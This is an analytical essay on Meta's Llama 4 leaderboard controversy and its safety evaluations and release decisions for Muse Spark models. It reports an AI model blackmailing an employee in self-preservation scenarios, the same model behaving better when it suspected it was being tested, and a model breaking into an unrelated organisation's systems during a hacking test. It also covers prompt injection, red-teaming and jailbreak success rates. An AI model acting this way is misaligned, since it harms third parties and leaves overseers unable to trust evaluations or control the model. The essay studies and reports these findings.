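LMArena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry method, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains. Simply counting how often each model wins would overrate a model that mostly faced weak opponents. Bradley–Terry gives each model a number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, A should win a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the votes between them.

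Suppose A has strength 4, B has strength 2 and C has strength 1. A should beat B two times in three, and so should B against C. A should beat C four times in five, even if the two have never been compared. Nobody knows the strengths in advance, so a computer finds the numbers that best fit all the votes.

LMArena then converts the strengths into points, on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. Doubling a model's strength adds about 120 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of votes, and one with a 20-point lead about 53 per cent.

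These ratings measure which answers people prefer, and people don't always prefer the correct ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's rating by making it more charming, without improving its mathematics or programming.

### Second place and 32nd place

The experimental version of Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. On 7 April, Nathan Lambert pointed out that a chart on Meta's website used this version, which Meta had "optimized for conversationality" and hadn't released. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* quotes him calling the results "fake". He thought the leaderboard version had a juvenile character, while the released one was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone. If he was right, the released version may have been the better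 product despite its lower score.

LMArena also objected. In a statement that Willison (2025) recorded on 8 April, it said that Meta's reading of its policy was not what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to add the released version to the leaderboard, and said it was updating its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in these contests the model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, often with emoticons.

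By 11 April users had found the released version in 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that most of the models above it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had been around for some time. The ranking probably understated how good the model was, because a small difference in score can move a model many places. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which draws on a wider range of tests, puts it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking at the time.

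Meta doesn't seem to have broken any explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid custom versions and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

The score was real, and Meta disclosed that it came from an experimental version, so "fake" is too strong. But Meta's claim about Maverick's ratio of performance to cost was still misleading. Such a ratio is meaningful only if both figures describe the same product, and people who downloaded Maverick did not get the model that scored 1417.

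### The accusation that Meta trained on the tests

An anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum made a more serious charge. The poster, who claimed to work on Meta's AI models, alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark questions into the training data, which can raise a model's scores without making it more capable. VentureBeat could not verify the post, and many readers doubted that it was authentic.

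Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the charge on X, writing that it was "simply not true and we would never do that". His statement did not address Lambert's complaint about the unreleased version. He said users were seeing mixed quality because the companies hosting the models needed several days to get their software working properly, as Meta had "dropped the models as soon as they were ready". This may explain some of the bad results, such as the score of 16 per cent that one user measured on 225 coding tasks. Al-Dahle was also admitting haste, as Meta could have given its partners those few days before the launch.

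Meta's figures for the released models do show progress. In its model card, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), Meta reports that Maverick scored 69.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, compared with 49.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI also found that scores on hard mathematics problems rose from 50 per cent for Meta's July 2024 model to 73 per cent for Maverick.

The claim about 10 million tokens is harder to defend. Andriy Burkov, a machine-learning author, objected that nobody had trained the model on prompts longer than 256,000 tokens, so its answers to longer ones would usually be poor. Meta gives the same training length but says the design lets Scout handle much longer text. In one test in the model card, the models translate between English and a little-documented language using a book about it. Scout scored 42.2 when translating from English with half the book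 and 39.7 with all of it, and even the whole book is far shorter than 10 million tokens.

### Meta's 27 private versions

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues published an investigation of LMArena. They analysed two million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 10 to Google and 27 to Meta, which had tested them shortly before launching Llama 4. Including LMArena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43.

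These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its developer. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor whose models LMArena ranks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* omits Meta's name from the abstract of its conference version, which refers to one provider that tested 27 variants before one took second place.

Testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates that score, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 people each toss a fair coin 100 times. Each should get about 50 heads, but the luckiest will probably get about 60, despite having no more skill than the others.

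The best of 27 results lies on average two standard deviations above the true value. The number of heads in 100 coin tosses has a standard deviation of five, so the best of 27 counts would be about 10 too high. The same arithmetic applies to leaderboard scores. Cohere entered two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95 per cent margin, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high.

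In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimates a smaller boost, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies roughly 10 points for 27 tests. It adds that the boost fades as new users vote. That is true for a model that stays on the leaderboard, but Meta advertised its score on launch day, before new votes had corrected it and when the publicity mattered most.

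Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that such figures depend almost entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. LMArena is right about this, and the test with identical copies is better evidence than the simulation.

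Luck can therefore explain only a small part of the fall from second place to 32nd. In Cohere's experiments, neighbouring models on the leaderboard were about four points apart. If the spacing was similar around Maverick, which is a rough assumption, a drop of 30 places would mean a difference of more than 100 points, and luck would explain 10 or 20 of them. Most of the difference probably came from tuning the experimental version to please voters.

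Singh and colleagues showed how such tuning might work. They trained three copies of a model on different amounts of data from LMArena and tested them on 500 requests from the site. The copy trained on none of this data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons with a small Llama model, and the copy trained on the most won 49.9 per cent. The two scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (66.5 and 65.9 per cent). LMArena objected that an AI model, not people, had judged the answers. That makes the size of the gain uncertain, but a model can evidently become much better at requests typical of the site without learning more about anything else. There is no evidence that Meta trained Llama 4 on LMArena data.

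Meta did not release the model that won in its private testing, so LMArena's best defence of such testing doesn't apply to it. LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which benefits everybody, but this is true only if they then release that model. LMArena also says that any developer may test privately, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January.

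LMArena changed its plans after the criticism. It said it would state explicitly that all developers may test several versions. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. Llama 4's score would probably have been marked provisional under this rule.

### What Yann LeCun said afterwards

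In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* adds his explanation that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

LeCun did not run the team that built Llama 4, and he was on bad terms with Meta's new AI leadership, so he had reason to be harsh. Still, he was a senior insider, and he confirmed that the team had picked model versions to suit the tests. His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can use different models for different benchmarks without training any of them on the test questions.

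It isn't clear how far the practice went. LeCun may have meant only the LMArena score, which was public knowledge within days. If he meant other benchmarks too, some of the scores in Meta's announcement may also have come from versions that nobody could download. It is therefore safer to judge the model by independent tests, like Epoch AI's, than by Meta's figures.

According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". If LeCun's account is accurate, Zuckerberg probably hadn't known how the team produced its results.

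The episode supports the prediction that falling behind leads to cutting corners, but it doesn't always. Llama 2 was about as far behind the frontier as Llama 4 on Epoch AI's index, yet in 2023 Meta published results in which ChatGPT clearly beat Llama 2 at answering questions truthfully.

### Did Meta test Llama 4 for danger?

Meta's model card covers both Scout and Maverick. It lists three critical risks, which are chemical, biological and similar weapons, child safety, and cyberattacks.

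For weapons, Meta wrote that it had used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to find out whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help attackers. For child safety, experts examined what the model could produce, and Meta extended its tests to prompts with several images. Meta reported no results for either.

Meta wrote more about cyberattacks. It identified the abilities an attacker would need from a model, including automating attacks and finding and exploiting security flaws, then used challenges to test Llama 4 and comparable models for them. It concluded that Llama 4 did not "introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". Meta didn't publish the challenges or the scores, so readers can't check this conclusion.

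For Llama 3, Meta published a long technical paper and a separate study of hacking. The OSAI Index, which tracks the openness of AI models, found no such paper for Llama 4. The table compares what Meta disclosed.

| Evidence | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Study of teams planning attacks with and without the model; no significant uplift, but no sample size or scores | Tests mentioned, no findings |
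| Cyberattacks | Study of 62 people with results; 23 attack runs by the model alone | Tests described briefly, one-sentence conclusion |
| Effect of the safety filter | 65 per cent fewer rule-breaking answers | Filter used in tests, no figures |
| Technical paper | Yes | None |

Meta's tests of Llama 3.1 had serious weaknesses, but the Center for AI Policy and others could criticise the tests because Meta had described them. Meta described too little of its work on Llama 4 for anyone to criticise it in the same way. It may have tested the model thoroughly without publishing the results, or it may have tested much less than before.

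Meta trained Llama 4 on text and images together from the start, but the model card doesn't mention any test of whether this made the models more useful for laboratory work with dangerous organisms. This gap is more worrying than it was for Llama 3.2, whose image models were existing text models with an image reader attached.

Meta also tested Llama 4 for everyday harms together with its filter, Llama Guard 3, which anyone with the weights can leave out.

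Meta did describe one new red-teaming method, Generative Offensive Agent Testing (GOAT), which uses a computer to simulate a moderately skilled attacker trying to manipulate the model over several turns of conversation. This frees human testers to look for unfamiliar weaknesses. Meta did not report how often GOAT succeeded, though for Llama 2 it had reported how many successful attacks an expert could write in an hour.

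In the announcement's section on safeguards, Meta gave figures only for political bias. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. In the model card, Meta also emphasised refusing fewer harmless requests. These are reasonable goals, since needless refusals annoy users without protecting anyone. But Meta gave no figure for how often Llama 4 still refused harmful requests.

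Llama 4 was less accessible in the European Union than earlier Llama models. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information about the models, reports that the licence barred people and companies based there from using Llama 4's multimodal models. That covered both Scout and Maverick, which handle images, whereas the small text models in Llama 3.2 had been exempt. Everywhere else, people could download the weights on launch day.

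Meta didn't mention its Frontier AI Framework in the Llama 4 announcement or model card. Its cyber tests did start from catastrophic outcomes, as the framework required. But Meta didn't report whether it had rated Llama 4's risk as moderate, high or critical, and the framework didn't require it to.

Meta may have thought that its framework didn't apply to Scout and Maverick, which trailed the frontier despite what the leaderboard score suggested. It could also have argued that they were safe to release because DeepSeek's stronger R1 was already available to download. Meta did not make that argument, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had judged Llama 4 safe under the framework or decided that the framework didn't cover it.

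## Why did Meta turn away from open release after Llama 4?

Meta launched its next flagship, Muse Spark, a year after Llama 4 and kept the weights private. Alexandr Wang, who runs the lab that built it, later said that safety checks had shown the model was unsuitable for open release. Meta's published tests largely support his claim that the model was dangerous. But Meta had begun to hedge about openness the previous summer, when its best model was still Llama 4 Maverick. By then, its heavy spending also gave it reasons to keep its work private.

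### From Behemoth to Muse Spark

In May 2025 Meta delayed Behemoth, the giant model it had previewed alongside Maverick, and later dropped it. Behemoth probably just wasn't good enough, since Meta was well behind its rivals and had recently embarrassed itself over Maverick's leaderboard score. Nothing suggests that Meta thought the model too dangerous to publish.

In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49 per cent stake in Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Wang, its first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). Scale mainly supplied contractors to label training data for AI developers, including Meta and OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025) described the reorganisation as a bet that unlimited capital, top talent and raw computing power would win the AI race.

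That July, Zuckerberg wrote in his letter on superintelligence that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". A year earlier, he had argued that open release was the safer course. This was a very limited commitment, because he didn't name any ability that would make a model too dangerous to publish. He may have been thinking ahead about risk, or preparing people for a closed model that he wanted for other reasons.

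Meta spent the next nine months rebuilding its training methods. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to open versions of its new models eventually. Its sources said Meta first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the models didn't add new levels of safety risk. Wang had also indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed.

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. In its launch post, Meta didn't explain why it kept the weights private or mention open release. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

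### The tests behind the "high risk" rating

Meta's preparedness report on Muse Spark runs to more than 150 pages and is dated 28 April, 20 days after launch. The launch post refers readers to the report for full results, so Meta may have edited the post later or published an earlier edition of the report. If the report first appeared on the 28th, people used the model for almost three weeks before outsiders could check the evidence for releasing it.

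Meta concluded that Muse Spark, without safeguards, was "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, meaning that it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to an attack. It based this on two groups of tests.

The first group of tests covers dual-use science, which is knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. Some questions involve troubleshooting a failed laboratory experiment, and their answers are harder to look up than a textbook fact. The table shows scores as percentages and includes Muse Spark Contemplating, a later version that reasons for longer.

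| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark | Muse Spark Contemplating | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 26.1 | 49.7 | 51.9 | 49.5 |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting (MBCT) | 41.2 | 54.4 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| Work with human pathogens (HPCT) | 44.9 | 55.7 | 60.9 | 63.0 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 64.7 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 77.5 |
| Weapons-related biology (WMDP-Bio) | 85.9 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 88.7 |
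| Weapons-related chemistry (WMDP-Chem) | 77.1 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 81.0 |

Muse Spark scored well above human experts on the troubleshooting tests and nearly twice as high as Maverick on virology. Meta had released Maverick's weights but did not release those of Muse Spark, its next model. The two models' scores are much closer on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In one study, experts scored about 60 per cent on a subset of its questions. Maverick already scored far above that when Meta released it, and Meta gave no biology scores for it at the time.

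Meta's commentary sometimes overstates Muse Spark's results, though overstating a model's abilities in a safety report is less dangerous than understating them. Meta described Muse Spark as matching or beating its peers on all but one of five tasks that required the model to use biological software, but GPT-5.4 scored higher on all five. The difference was small on some tasks and large on others. For example, Muse Spark scored 60 and GPT-5.4 scored 100 on finding the protein a virus uses to bind to a cell.

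The second group of tests bears more directly on weapons. Meta worked with the company Faculty to identify 44 steps at which an attacker would probably get stuck. Fifteen concern chemical weapons, 16 biological weapons, and 13 practical matters such as planning and avoiding detection. Meta used a helpful-only version of Muse Spark, which had not gone through alignment training. Even this version often refused, so the testers also changed its instructions to prevent refusals. They then asked it for complete procedures and scored the answers against a marking scheme that experts had written for each task.

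An answer was "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the available points on average, and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70 per cent. Muse Spark's answers were at least "possibly enabling" on 30 of the 44 tasks (10 chemical, 8 biological and 12 practical). (The biological count comes from Meta's chart. Meta's text gives 53 per cent, which no whole number of tasks out of 16 can produce.) A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers.

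These results are worrying, but they fall short of showing that a beginner could make a weapon with Muse Spark. The pass marks are somewhat arbitrary. The experts also listed critical failures for each task, but Meta left these out of the scores because the experts disagreed so much about how to define them. An answer could therefore earn 70 per cent of the points and still contain a mistake that ruins the procedure. Meta lists no study in which people tried to plan an attack with the model's help, as teams had done with Llama 3.

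However, the model had no web access or other tools, so the results probably understate what it could do in a full product. Meta was right to treat uncertainty on this subject as a reason for caution.

### An open-weight model that scored about the same

Meta also gave the 44 tasks to three unnamed open-weight models. The best reached the lower mark on 29, one fewer than Muse Spark, but did slightly better on the biological tasks. The second-best reached it on 12.

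The comparison may overstate how well the best open model did, because Meta also used that model to grade all the answers, and a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Still, a difference of one task in 44 is tiny. Anyone can already download a model about as good as Muse Spark at the steps Meta worries about most.

Keeping Muse Spark closed therefore protected the world less than its risk rating suggests. Meta could have used this fact to justify publishing the weights under the 2025 framework, but under version 2 it rated Muse Spark high-risk despite the open model's score. This is the clearest sign so far that the rewritten rules affected a decision about danger.

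### What Meta did to lower the risk

The launch post lists three kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data, further training to refuse dangerous requests, and guardrails around the finished product. Meta also tries to deter people who keep asking dangerous questions, and looks for suspicious patterns in what users ask over long periods. It withheld the details to avoid helping people get round these measures.

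Meta published refusal rates to show that the safeguards work. Meta AI, the product built on Muse Spark, refused 98.0 per cent of the harmful requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 refused 74.7 per cent, while the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 refused 21.2 and 13.3 per cent. Meta AI also refused 86.7 per cent of the virology questions that experts thought a model should refuse, compared with 47.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.6 per cent for GPT-5.4.

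The testers also disguised the BioTIER requests in five standard ways, for example as poems or encyclopedia articles. Meta AI still refused more than 92 per cent of the requests in each disguise, far above the 40 per cent in Meta's framework.

However, these were fixed tricks, and a determined person adapts. Elsewhere in the report, Meta tested adaptive attacks using requests that broke its general content rules. A simulated attacker that changed its approach over several turns succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time against Muse Spark without its guardrails, compared with 37.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta hadn't yet run such attacks on the biological safeguards, though it planned to look into them. It's a pity that it didn't do so before launch, because biology was the one area it had rated high-risk.

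Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". This seems reasonable for a chatbot that Meta can monitor and fix, though outsiders can't judge the monitoring. The rating also depends on how people access the model. Meta said the product it had assessed had no API, and it postponed, until a later deployment called for it, a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new kinds of biological weapons. Yet Meta offered a private API preview from the first day. Only a few selected users had access, but Meta itself wrote that the model's skill with biological software mattered most when people could connect it to that software, for example through an API.

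In an open release, only one of these safeguards would have lasted, the filtering of the training data. That filtering had evidently left a lot of dangerous knowledge in the model, since the helpful-only version did so well on the 44 tasks. Meta didn't test what attackers could do by training the model further, because it assumed users would never have the weights.

### A model that often knew it was being tested

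Meta rated Muse Spark's risk "moderate or lower" for cyberattacks and loss of control, even before safeguards. The cyber rating looks sound because the model solved 70 per cent of isolated hacking problems but completed none of ten realistic attacks that required it to break into several machines in sequence.

The rating for loss of control is harder to assess, because a model that behaves well only during tests would mislead its developer. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before launch and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Muse Spark called scenarios "alignment traps", named Apollo in its reasoning, and concluded that it should behave honestly because somebody was evaluating it.

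Meta then searched Muse Spark's written reasoning in the company's own alignment tests for suggestions that the model was being tested. These appeared in 17.6 per cent of cases on average when the test was public, but in only 1.0 per cent when Meta had kept it private. The model's training data may have included material about the public tests, or the private ones may have seemed more realistic.

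Next, Meta checked whether Muse Spark behaved differently when it suspected a test, and found a significant difference in three evaluations. In all three, the model did better when it suspected a test, which is the worrying direction. On questions that no one could answer from the information given, it correctly declined to answer 82 per cent of the time when it suspected a test and 57 per cent when it didn't. When asked about images that were missing, it made something up 14 per cent of the time when it suspected a test and 32 per cent when it didn't. In the third evaluation, it followed its instructions slightly better when it suspected a test. Suspicion may not be the cause, since a question that is obviously a test may also be easier to get right.

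Meta's summary lists 3 of 20 evaluations in which Muse Spark behaved differently when it suspected a test. But the detailed analysis covers only 10 evaluations, because the model showed no suspicion in the rest. Its behaviour therefore differed in about a third of the evaluations where it did suspect a test.

Meta decided that the finding was no reason to delay the release. It found that the model almost never said it suspected a test when its dangerous abilities were being tested, though Meta acknowledged that a model could suspect a test without writing this down. The problem matters less for chemical and biological weapons, where Meta had already assumed the model was dangerous, than for loss of control, where the lower rating depends partly on the model behaving in tests as it would in real use.

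Some of that behaviour was bad even under test. In one set of scenarios, Muse Spark manages a fictional company's email and learns that the company plans to replace it or change its goals. It can protect itself only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an employee. Muse Spark did so in 47.7 per cent of cases, whereas GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In its framework, Meta gives 50 per cent as an example of the highest score it will accept on this type of test, and the margin of error on Muse Spark's score extends above that limit. The limit is very generous, given that the two leading rivals scored zero. Meta's defence is that Muse Spark had no such powers as a chatbot, which was true at launch.

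### The second report

The launch post also announced Contemplating mode, which Meta said it would roll out gradually. Meta dated its report on this version 3 June, eight weeks later. It rated the risk the same as before: high without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them.

There is less evidence about Contemplating. It did better than Muse Spark on five of the six science tests in the table above, but the second report has no new results from the 44 tasks that most influenced the original rating. Repeating those tasks couldn't have moved the model out of the high-risk category, but it could have shown how much more dangerous the extra reasoning made it, and so how strong the safeguards had to be. Meta assumed that the new version was no better than the old at practical hacking, because people could use it only through a chat window.

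Meta rechecked the safeguards. Refusals on BioTIER fell from 98.0 to 95.4 per cent, so the share of harmful requests that got through rose from 2.0 to 4.6 per cent. Refusals about chemical weapons rose slightly, to 99.8 per cent. The score on MASK, the honesty test, fell from 89.1 to 82.5 per cent. None of these changes is alarming, and all the scores are well within Meta's limits. But Contemplating was a little more capable and, on two of these three measures, a little less safe. The summary tends to obscure this by emphasising continuity.

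### Safety or money?

Wang told Bloomberg that Meta kept Muse Spark closed because the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", according to telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He singled out biological risk but said several other risks were also elevated. BestHub's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, another summary of his views, lists biochemistry, hacking and loss of control as the areas that triggered safety checks.

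That list is longer than the one in Meta's report, which rated only chemical and biological risk high. Wang may have exaggerated, or he may have been referring to the sensitive first stage of Meta's tests, whose warnings are provisional.

Good evidence supports the safety explanation. The test results are detailed and unflattering, and the rules Meta had just published would have made an open release of this model very hard to justify. Axios had also reported the safety reason before the launch, so Wang didn't invent it afterwards to placate disappointed developers.

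But Axios also reported a second reason, that Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary, and there is evidence for this one too. Meta wrote that its new methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Having spent billions to get that advantage, Meta had an obvious motive not to share it, though publishing weights would reveal the model's design but not the data or training methods. Axios saw the plan as a hedge, open enough to attract developers but closed where the biggest models gave Meta an edge. It noted that Alibaba, another champion of openness, had also recently kept its most powerful models closed.

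A weakness of the commercial explanation is that Meta was hardly selling Muse Spark. The app was free and few outsiders had access to the API. If Meta wanted revenue from the model, it wasn't trying to get it quickly. Crypto.news reports that Meta's shares rose 9 per cent on launch day, but investors may simply have been relieved that the model was good.

Meta's promises at launch are hard to reconcile with Wang's account. In a statement quoted by crypto.news, he said that bigger models were already in development, "with plans to open-source future versions". If biological risk stopped Meta from releasing Muse Spark openly, a bigger model should normally be harder to release that way. Meta would first need a way to remove the dangerous knowledge, and it didn't describe one.

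Probably both reasons were real, and either would have been enough to keep the weights private. Meta's internal records could show which came first. If the early warnings about biology came before the decision to stay closed, Wang's account would be much stronger. If Meta had settled on a closed flagship in the summer of 2025, when it was hiring Wang and Zuckerberg was writing his letter, the safety tests can only have confirmed a choice it had already made. The lack of any test of further training doesn't show which came first, because Meta would not have needed one either way.

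Meta's later releases are also evidence of its motives. A company worried mainly about danger would keep any model that is as good at biology closed until it had tested a version that attackers had retrained, but would willingly publish a harmless model, even its best one. A company worried mainly about money would publish models once they were no longer its best product. Meta's position relative to its rivals is weak evidence of which worry mattered more, because it withheld Behemoth when it was far behind, Muse Spark when it was catching up, and Muse Wonder when it had almost caught up.

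In August 2026, four months after launching Muse Spark, Meta announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Meta was protecting its best product. It also doesn't fit easily with Wang's explanation, unless Meta had found a way to make a stronger version of the same model safe to release openly.

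## How did Meta come to release open weights again in 2026?

Meta started publishing weights again on 10 August 2026 with a small model called Muse Glimmer. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, its flagship two months earlier. The timing looks odd because in July Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 dangerous in one more field than the original Muse Spark, and on 5 August it disclosed that the model had broken into another organisation's computers during a test.

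Mark Zuckerberg argued that putting AI in many hands is itself a safeguard. Even if he is right in general, Meta still had to show that Muse Spark Open was safe without the filters and monitoring that protect its closed models. Its announcement of the model contains very little evidence of this.

### Muse Spark 1.1's two "high risk" ratings

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and now offered its API to outside developers in general, who could connect the model to their own software and let it use tools. That makes a model more useful to everyone, including attackers, so in its evaluation report Meta treated the API as the riskiest way to use Muse Spark 1.1 and focused the assessment on it.

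As in April, Meta couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to a chemical or biological attack. This time it couldn't rule that out for cyberattacks either. It again rated the risk of loss of control "moderate or lower".

The table shows the main hacking results as the percentage of tasks each model solved at the first attempt. Meta tested versions of its own models without refusal training. Some of the figures for other companies' models come from their developers, who used different set-ups, so small differences mean little.

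| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Reproducing flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| Turning a known flaw into a working attack (ExploitGym) | – | 0.8 | 14.8 | – |
| Attacks across several machines (CyScenarioBench) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |

The "high risk" rating was cautious given these figures. Muse Spark 1.1 solved nearly all the puzzles, but so did its rivals, and it failed almost completely at the two hardest tests. Meta could have made a decent case for "moderate", particularly since models that were better at hacking were already on sale. It chose the higher rating anyway, as it had for biology in April even though an open-weight model scored about the same.

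The model had also become better at using biological software, with its score on Meta's own tasks rising from 39.2 to 55.2 (GPT-5.5 scored 67.4). Meta had written in April that this skill mattered most when people could connect a model to such software, which the API now let them do.

To bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower", Meta adapted April's mix of refusals, deterrence and monitoring for the API. The finished version of Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7 per cent of the harmful biology requests in BioTIER, and 96.8 per cent when testers disguised them. In one set of cyber tests, 2.8 per cent of attempts to get harmful help from it succeeded, compared with 39.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 42.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. But it also refused more of the harmless requests in that set than GPT-5.5 did, at 5.7 per cent compared with 1.3 per cent.

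Refusals alone are a weak defence against a patient attacker, even when only 2.8 per cent of attempts succeed. If someone words a request 50 different ways, and each version has an independent 2.8 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent (1 − 0.972⁵⁰ ≈ 0.76). The real figure is probably lower, because a request that fails once will often fail again. Still, Meta also needs the monitoring so that it can spot someone making 50 such requests and cut them off.

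Meta also measured the refusal rates for chemical and biological requests with the system-level guardrails switched on, so they don't show how often the model would refuse without them.

Other results suggest the model itself had become better behaved. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* had acknowledged in April that the model was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. On AgentDojo, a test of this weakness, the attackers' success rate fell from 11.9 to 0.7 per cent, and Meta ran its agent tests without system-level defences. In the scenarios where Muse Spark could protect itself by blackmailing an employee or doing something similarly harmful, the rate of such behaviour fell from 47.7 to 1.1 per cent.

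These are big improvements, but the original Muse Spark often detected that it was being tested, and its successor seems better able to do so. Its score on a test of situational awareness, roughly how well a model can infer its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1. Good behaviour in a test is somewhat weaker evidence when the model may have detected that it is being tested.

### A break-in during a test

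The incident that Meta disclosed on 5 August happened during an evaluation by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) summarises Meta's disclosure and the press reports that followed. Irregular was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. A set-up error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and Muse Spark 1.1 went online, exploited a security flaw and broke into an unrelated organisation's systems. Meta shared preliminary findings without naming the victim and said it was still investigating.

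OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches by their own models. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democratic senator from Delaware, called the three companies' cases the first publicly confirmed instances of frontier models launching unauthorised attacks on real people and companies. She wrote to Zuckerberg on 7 August and requested answers within a month. She asked when Meta first noticed the attack and when it told the victim, whether anybody was watching the test as it ran, and who at Meta may approve running a model with reduced refusals. She also asked whether the reduced safeguards or the instructions had encouraged the attack, and whether any Meta model had done something like this before.

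Some of her language is stronger than the facts in her letter support. She wrote of "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" and of models' successful efforts to get online. But in Meta's case nobody had blocked the model's internet connection, and Irregular had asked it to hack something. The model may have mistaken the organisation for part of the exercise. She sensibly asked for the full transcripts, which might settle whether it did.

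A mistake of that kind would still be serious, because checking that a target is in bounds is a basic part of a human security tester's job. The incident also casts some doubt on what Meta's scores mean. Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time on CyScenarioBench, which Irregular built, yet it got into a real organisation without help. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark's targets are hard and some real ones are easy. If so, a model can do badly on the hardest tests and still cause damage.

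Meta and Irregular can fix a badly configured test environment. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to the internet deliberately.

### Zuckerberg's argument for wide distribution

Five days after the disclosure, Zuckerberg published his case in *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay about how superintelligence could be made safe. He argued that no single AI can be good for everybody because people want different things, so safety must come from a balance of power in which people and institutions with competing interests check each other.

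In one of his thought experiments, a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. In another, a person who alone had a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair the flaws in their own systems. He repeated his 2024 argument that the authorities would have more computing power than criminals, and added that they would sometimes have better models too. On this view, the most dangerous thing a leading AI company can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

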